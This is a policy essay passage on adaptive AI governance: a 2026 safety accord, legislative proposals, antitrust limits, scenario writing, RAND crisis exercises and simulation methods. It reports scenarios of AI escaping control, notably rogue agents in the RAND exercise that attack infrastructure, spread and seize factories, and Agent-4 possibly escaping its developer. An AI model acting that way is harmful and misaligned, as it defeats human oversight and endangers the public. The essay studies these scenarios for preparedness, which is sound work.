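On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding. Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026),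 in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This may be slightly harsh, since outside auditors could find problems that a company would prefer to ignore. But they would need a standard to judge the company against, and some power to make it act.

Amodei wants Congress to go further. His essay of November 30 proposes five principles for legislation:

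- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators who work inside the companies
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- controls on the pace of frontier AI

The fourth comes closest to a tripwire, because it would require developers to slow down once AI was improving itself too fast. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. The prospects may improve when Democrats take control of Congress in January, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the White House might resist.

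OpenAI published its proposal for shared limits on the same day. No developer would pass these limits without sufficient safeguards, and the limits would change as confidence in safety and human abilities grew. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is fair as long as OpenAI specifies neither the first threshold nor who could require a pause. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* suggests that an agreement should also name who reviews the evidence.

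Even a specific numerical limit could treat companies differently. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, but Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of 25 percent. If the first treats the word as one token, its log-perplexity is 1.39. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each 50 percent, its log-perplexity is 0.69, so it would seem much closer to the limit even though both models predicted the word equally well. Measuring log-perplexity per word or per character would solve this particular problem.

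The table compares these laws and proposals as adaptive plans.

| Law or proposal | Trigger | Response | Way to update |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A critical incident, or a threshold in the developer's own framework | Report the incident; follow the framework | The developer reviews its framework yearly and explains changes |
| New York's RAISE Act | A critical incident | Report within 72 hours | The developer can revise its framework |
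| Illinois audit law | A yearly date, from 2028 | Independent audit | Audits may reveal outdated practices |
| EU code of practice | Risk levels that the developer sets | More safeguards, or no release | Reassessment at least once a year |
| White House accord | None reported | Controls, audits and board oversight | None reported |
| Amodei's principles | AI improves itself too fast | A legal speed limit | Congress would have to write one |
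| OpenAI's proposal | A series of limits, with the first not yet set | Stop until safeguards are sufficient | Limits change with confidence in safety and human abilities |

The state laws specify when a developer must report but mostly let the developer decide when to stop. Amodei's and OpenAI's proposals would take some of that decision away from individual companies, but they are not yet in force.

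### The antitrust obstacle

Companies may break the law if they agree among themselves to slow down. US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to delay better products could look like an agreement to limit supply. A safety motive may not excuse such a promise. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that competition would lead to dangerous work.

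That case concerned prices, and many industries lawfully share safety standards. AI companies could probably compare test methods or share incident reports with little legal risk. Agreeing on release dates or the length of a training pause would be much riskier. A public promise to stop if two named rivals also stop carries a risk between these two, because a court might see it as an invitation to make a deal.

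The simplest solution is for government to set the limit, since companies would then be obeying a law rather than making an agreement. Congress could also exempt certain safety agreements from antitrust law, but a broad exemption could help the leading companies protect their position and avoid the expense of competing. An exemption would be safer if it covered only published agreements, expired after a year or two, and required an official to confirm the safety reason. A registry could reduce the legal risk by accepting filings only about emergency responses, not product plans.

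No court can reliably enforce promises between rival states, although antitrust law does not stand in their way. Mengesha considers a uniform global system unrealistic for now and suggests that countries begin with compatible procedures. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* similarly calls for common measurements and incident reporting. Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps toward an incident hotline with China. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, though it cannot make either pause.

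### The politics of revision

Research on adaptive policy has paid little attention to who gains and loses when a policy changes. In *The Politics of Policy Robustness*, El-Taliawi and Goyal (2026) examined 312 publications and found that only 15 used terms from four leading theories of policy change in their titles or abstracts, and some of those matches were accidental. A search of titles and abstracts will miss some discussion of politics, but the publications also rarely cited the main works on these theories.

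El-Taliawi and Goyal argue that features meant to keep a policy flexible can make it rigid or easier to attack. They describe four ways this can happen, each of which could affect AI policy. Supporters of a policy may resist changes that threaten their beliefs, as safety groups might if evidence suggested that a limit they had fought for was in the wrong place. A policy also creates groups with an interest in keeping it, such as companies that make their money from a particular test. Officials who get more warnings than they can handle may ignore a trigger for revising the policy. And opponents can use a scheduled review to replace the policy.

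The last of these is a serious objection to fixed review dates. Planners can partly answer it by keeping the existing rule in force if a review ends without agreement, and by letting routine reviews change the tests but not the required level of safety. A legislature could still repeal the whole policy.

El-Taliawi and Goyal drew these mechanisms from general theories and did not measure how often they cause adaptive policies to fail. But Sowell's cases also show that politics matters. The air safety board needed an act of Congress to become independent, and the Dutch public, which has long understood the danger of the sea, strongly supports flood reviews. AI policies have no comparable history. The Illinois audits may create their own defenders, since auditors will earn money from the work, but those auditors might later oppose replacing audits with something better.

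## Rehearsing the plan in stories, exercises and simulations

Officials can find some conflicts by comparing written plans in a registry, but other faults appear only when somebody follows a plan step by step. For example, a step may rely on technology nobody has built, or on a rival acting against its own interests. Planners can look for such faults by writing a story in which governments and companies carry out the plan, by asking people to act it out, or by simulating it on a computer.

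### Written scenarios

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) proposes that anyone who recommends an AI policy test it by writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The story follows one plan through one future in detail, whereas a set of scenarios covers many futures briefly. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether each company and government is acting in its own best interests, given what the others are doing.

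The group applies the test to liability. In its example, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is using an AI system, Agent-4, to speed up its research 50 times, but doesn't know whether the system can be trusted. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it carries on, but shutting the system down would give up its two-month lead over a Chinese rival. Liability may have prevented some risky releases earlier, but it does little to resolve this choice.

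Supporters of liability can reply that they are worried about criminals misusing AI, in which case courts would still exist to make the developer pay. They can also defend liability as one part of a larger package. The group accepts both replies. For a policy of this kind, it suggests finding a story in which the policy changes the ending, then asking how much the writer had to distort the facts to reach that ending.

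The test also changed the group's own plan. The group wanted a story in which the United States and China agreed to pause before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. But neither country could have checked that the other was keeping its promise, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. The group added a crash program to develop it earlier in the story, and changed its current policy priorities to match. Someone arguing for a pause in the abstract could easily have overlooked how long this technology takes to develop.

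The group had promised a full scenario of what the US government should do, along with a "policy playbook". The scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, took most of the team's time for a year and came out on July 9, 2026. The playbook seems to have become a set of supplements on verification, transparency, security and other subjects. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, publish all AI research and delay superintelligence until 2040. If either country breaks the deal, the other can destroy its data centers.

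The plan is detailed enough for critics to find specific faults. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the deal would pause software progress from about 2030 while computing power grew a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase in computing power makes a takeoff five times faster, a takeoff that would have lasted a year would last about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033 (365/5²), and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040 (365/5⁴). Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, gives a range of 3.5 to 8 for the speedup per tenfold increase, so the 2033 takeoff would last between six days and a month.

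The threat to destroy data centers is supposed to prevent such a collapse. But a country that carried out the threat would lose its own data centers in return, so it might hesitate for a few days, which could be too long. Forethought would rather limit computing first and let software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that went badly, but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. The harbor town reasoned the same way when it chose a first step that left later ones open.

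Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements between the two governments. In the story, when they disagree about a risky training method, their leaders bargain and threaten each other until they agree on a ban. A member of the Plan A side replied that they would welcome a better procedure, and that even this arrangement is better than the present one. That may be true, but a government would want to know how disputes would be settled before giving a rival so much power over its economy.

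Writing a scenario can also mislead its writers. The AI Futures Project warns that they may become more confident after working out many details, even though they are still confused about the parts they skipped. They may also anchor on one story, because people judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it. The group therefore recommends policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds.

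Larsen wants people to write equally detailed scenarios for rival plans, such as an indefinite halt or an international limit on chips. Until they do, comparisons will be unfair to Plan A, because its faults are easier to see. The scenarios need not take a year to write. Even a one-page story can expose a missing step, although its writer decides how everyone in it reacts.

### Exercises

In an exercise, other people make those decisions. RAND runs two-hour games in which players respond to an invented AI crisis. Girven, who works on the games, says RAND has run nine crises a total of 52 times, taking more than 1,400 hours of players' time. That is about 27 hours per run across all players, not including the work of RAND's staff.

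*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one crisis scenario, held over two months starting in spring 2025. Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The third group had only one official, while the last was all officials.

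The players acted as the president's senior national security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading around the world and had begun to take over factories.

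The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to act forcefully to deter further moves, for example against Taiwan. If an AI had escaped human control, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They thought the government could hardly do both, so they looked for actions that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. In the second turn they wanted to attack the AI but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

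They found that the government lacked:

- a fast way to analyze an AI system and trace its origin or owner
- the ability to shut down selected machines, with help from the companies that make and run them
- secure communications, and backups for services such as food, finance and health care
- a channel to China for this kind of emergency
- a detailed response plan

A tripwire defined only as "respond to a major cyberattack" would have failed in this exercise, because the right response depended on the cause. The plan would need either a second signpost to identify the attacker or a first response that suits every attacker. Developers might have learned something similar by rehearsing a break-in during testing before the real ones happened.

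Four runs can reveal a fault, but they can't show how common it is. Suppose a quarter of all groups would make a serious mistake. If the runs are independent, the chance that the mistake never appears is 32 percent in four runs (0.75⁴) and about 6 percent in ten. RAND has run an exercise on another crisis, a pandemic from an AI-generated virus, ten times with 119 participants. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning.

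The design of the game also affects what players conclude. Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the rogue AI, but RAND had written a scenario in which the AI had already spread almost everywhere. The players also knew that no lives, profits or careers depended on their choices.

No group had a prepared plan, so the runs can't show whether one would have helped. Smith and colleagues call their findings an initial view. In later runs, they may give players some of the missing capabilities or ask them to criticize a ready-made playbook. Comparing groups with and without a playbook would give much better evidence of whether planning helps.

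### Simulations

A computer can test a policy against far more combinations of assumptions than people can act out. In exploratory modeling, the technique behind Robust Decision Making, analysts run these tests to find the assumptions under which the policy fails.

The earlier tripwire for a secure data center is a very small example. Its trigger is a task length of 10 hours, and the dangerous level is 160 hours, which is four doublings later. Suppose each doubling takes 1.5, 3 or 7 months, and the response takes 9, 12 or 18 months. The data center is ready in time in five of the nine combinations. It is late whenever doubling takes 1.5 months, and also when doubling takes 3 months and the response takes 18. If the developer halves the response time by preparing in advance, the data center is ready in time in eight of the nine.

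This model leaves out everyone else. A fuller one would represent companies, governments and the public as separate agents, each with rules for reacting to the others. A rival might speed up when it learned that the developer had paused, or it might pause too. Analysts who did not know which rule was right could test the policy under both.

*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance* (Drescher, 2026) proposes an open-source model of this kind for think tanks, perhaps with a consultancy to adapt it to each one. Drescher was not aware of anyone doing this for AI governance. Think tanks could use the model, for example, to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made. Drescher lists three forms the move could take and four possible outcomes for the chip factories, which gives 12 combinations before accounting for Washington's preparations.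 However, think tanks that rely on a shared model may all make the same mistake.

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, tried a different kind of simulation, in which language models rewrite stories and rate them. They studied three harms that generative AI could cause through the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. The method has four steps:

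1. The researchers take three short stories about one harm, set about five years in the future.
2. A program picks a package of measures from a list that members of the public suggested, such as requiring news publishers to disclose their use of AI.
3. A language model rewrites the stories as if the package were in force. A model then rates how severe and widespread the harm is before and after.
4. The program scores the package, combines parts of the better packages into new ones, and repeats the process until the scores stop improving.

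The list for political manipulation had 31 measures, which allows more than 2 billion packages, so the program could not try them all. Its score for each package was

$$F = \alpha M - \beta C + \gamma D$$

where $M$ is the reduction in harm, $C$ is the cost as the researchers judged it, and $D$ is public support. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much each counts. The table shows how the chosen packages changed with the weights, averaged over the three harms.

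| Weights | Measures chosen | Reduction in severity (on a 5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, cost and support equally | 1 | 1.28 |
| Half on harm, a quarter each on cost and support | 5 | 1.58 |
| Harm and cost only | 3 | 1.67 |
| Harm and support only | 7 | 1.73 |
| Harm only | 11 | 1.76 |

Three well-chosen measures achieved 95 percent of the reduction in severity achieved by eleven. When the program ignored cost, two-thirds of its runs included at least one measure that the researchers had judged legally or technically impossible, such as a ban on using AI to misrepresent facts. One run cost $60 to $180 and took a couple of days.

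The study measured how harmful the stories seemed, not whether the measures would work. The model's severity ratings matched average human ratings fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79. But in the larger set of ratings used to develop the model, individual people hardly agreed with one another, scoring 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A story written by a language model can also show a measure succeeding while leaving out how companies might evade it. The method could help officials shorten a long list of ideas, as Barnett and colleagues intend, but no policymakers have tested it yet.

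Engineers can trust a flood model more than planners can trust any existing model of AI policy, because water follows known physics and engineers can test their model by running it on past storms and comparing the results with tide records. Nobody has equations for how a company will react when a rival pauses development, or records of earlier AI takeoffs to test them on. Governments might also change their behavior after reading an AI policy model's results. But planners can measure some inputs directly, including how long their own organization takes to respond.

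### A drill for one tripwire

A developer could rehearse the data-center tripwire in a few days:

1. **A signal arrives.** Without warning, the outside evaluator sends a test result marked as a drill. It puts the task length at 7 hours, with a range of 4 to 12. The top of the range is above 10 hours, so the tripwire has been reached.
2. **A named person decides.** The executive responsible has to order the response or publish a reason for changing it. Someone playing the head of sales reports that a rival is about to release a similar model.
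3. **Staff time the response.** They record when the executive saw the result and when the order went out. They also ask builders and suppliers for current delivery dates.
4. **Planners correct the lead time.** They replace their estimates with the times from the drill and recalculate the trigger.

Suppose the executive needed a month instead of two weeks because nobody had decided whether the board had to approve the spending. Suppose also that a supplier now needs longer to deliver power equipment.

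| Stage | Estimate | After the drill |
|---|---|---|
| Longest wait for the next test | 1 month | 1 month |
| Testing | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Decision | 2 weeks | 1 month |
| Construction | 10 months | 12.5 months |
| Total | 12 months | 15 months |

If task length doubles every three months, the developer would have to lower the trigger from 10 hours to 5 to allow for the extra three months. The developer could instead get the board's approval and order the power equipment in advance, then repeat the drill to see how much time that saved.

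Some drills should end with the evaluator withdrawing the result, so that staff also practice standing down. Others should test emergency controls, such as OpenAI's system for halting a job, and measure how long people take to notice the problem and give the order.
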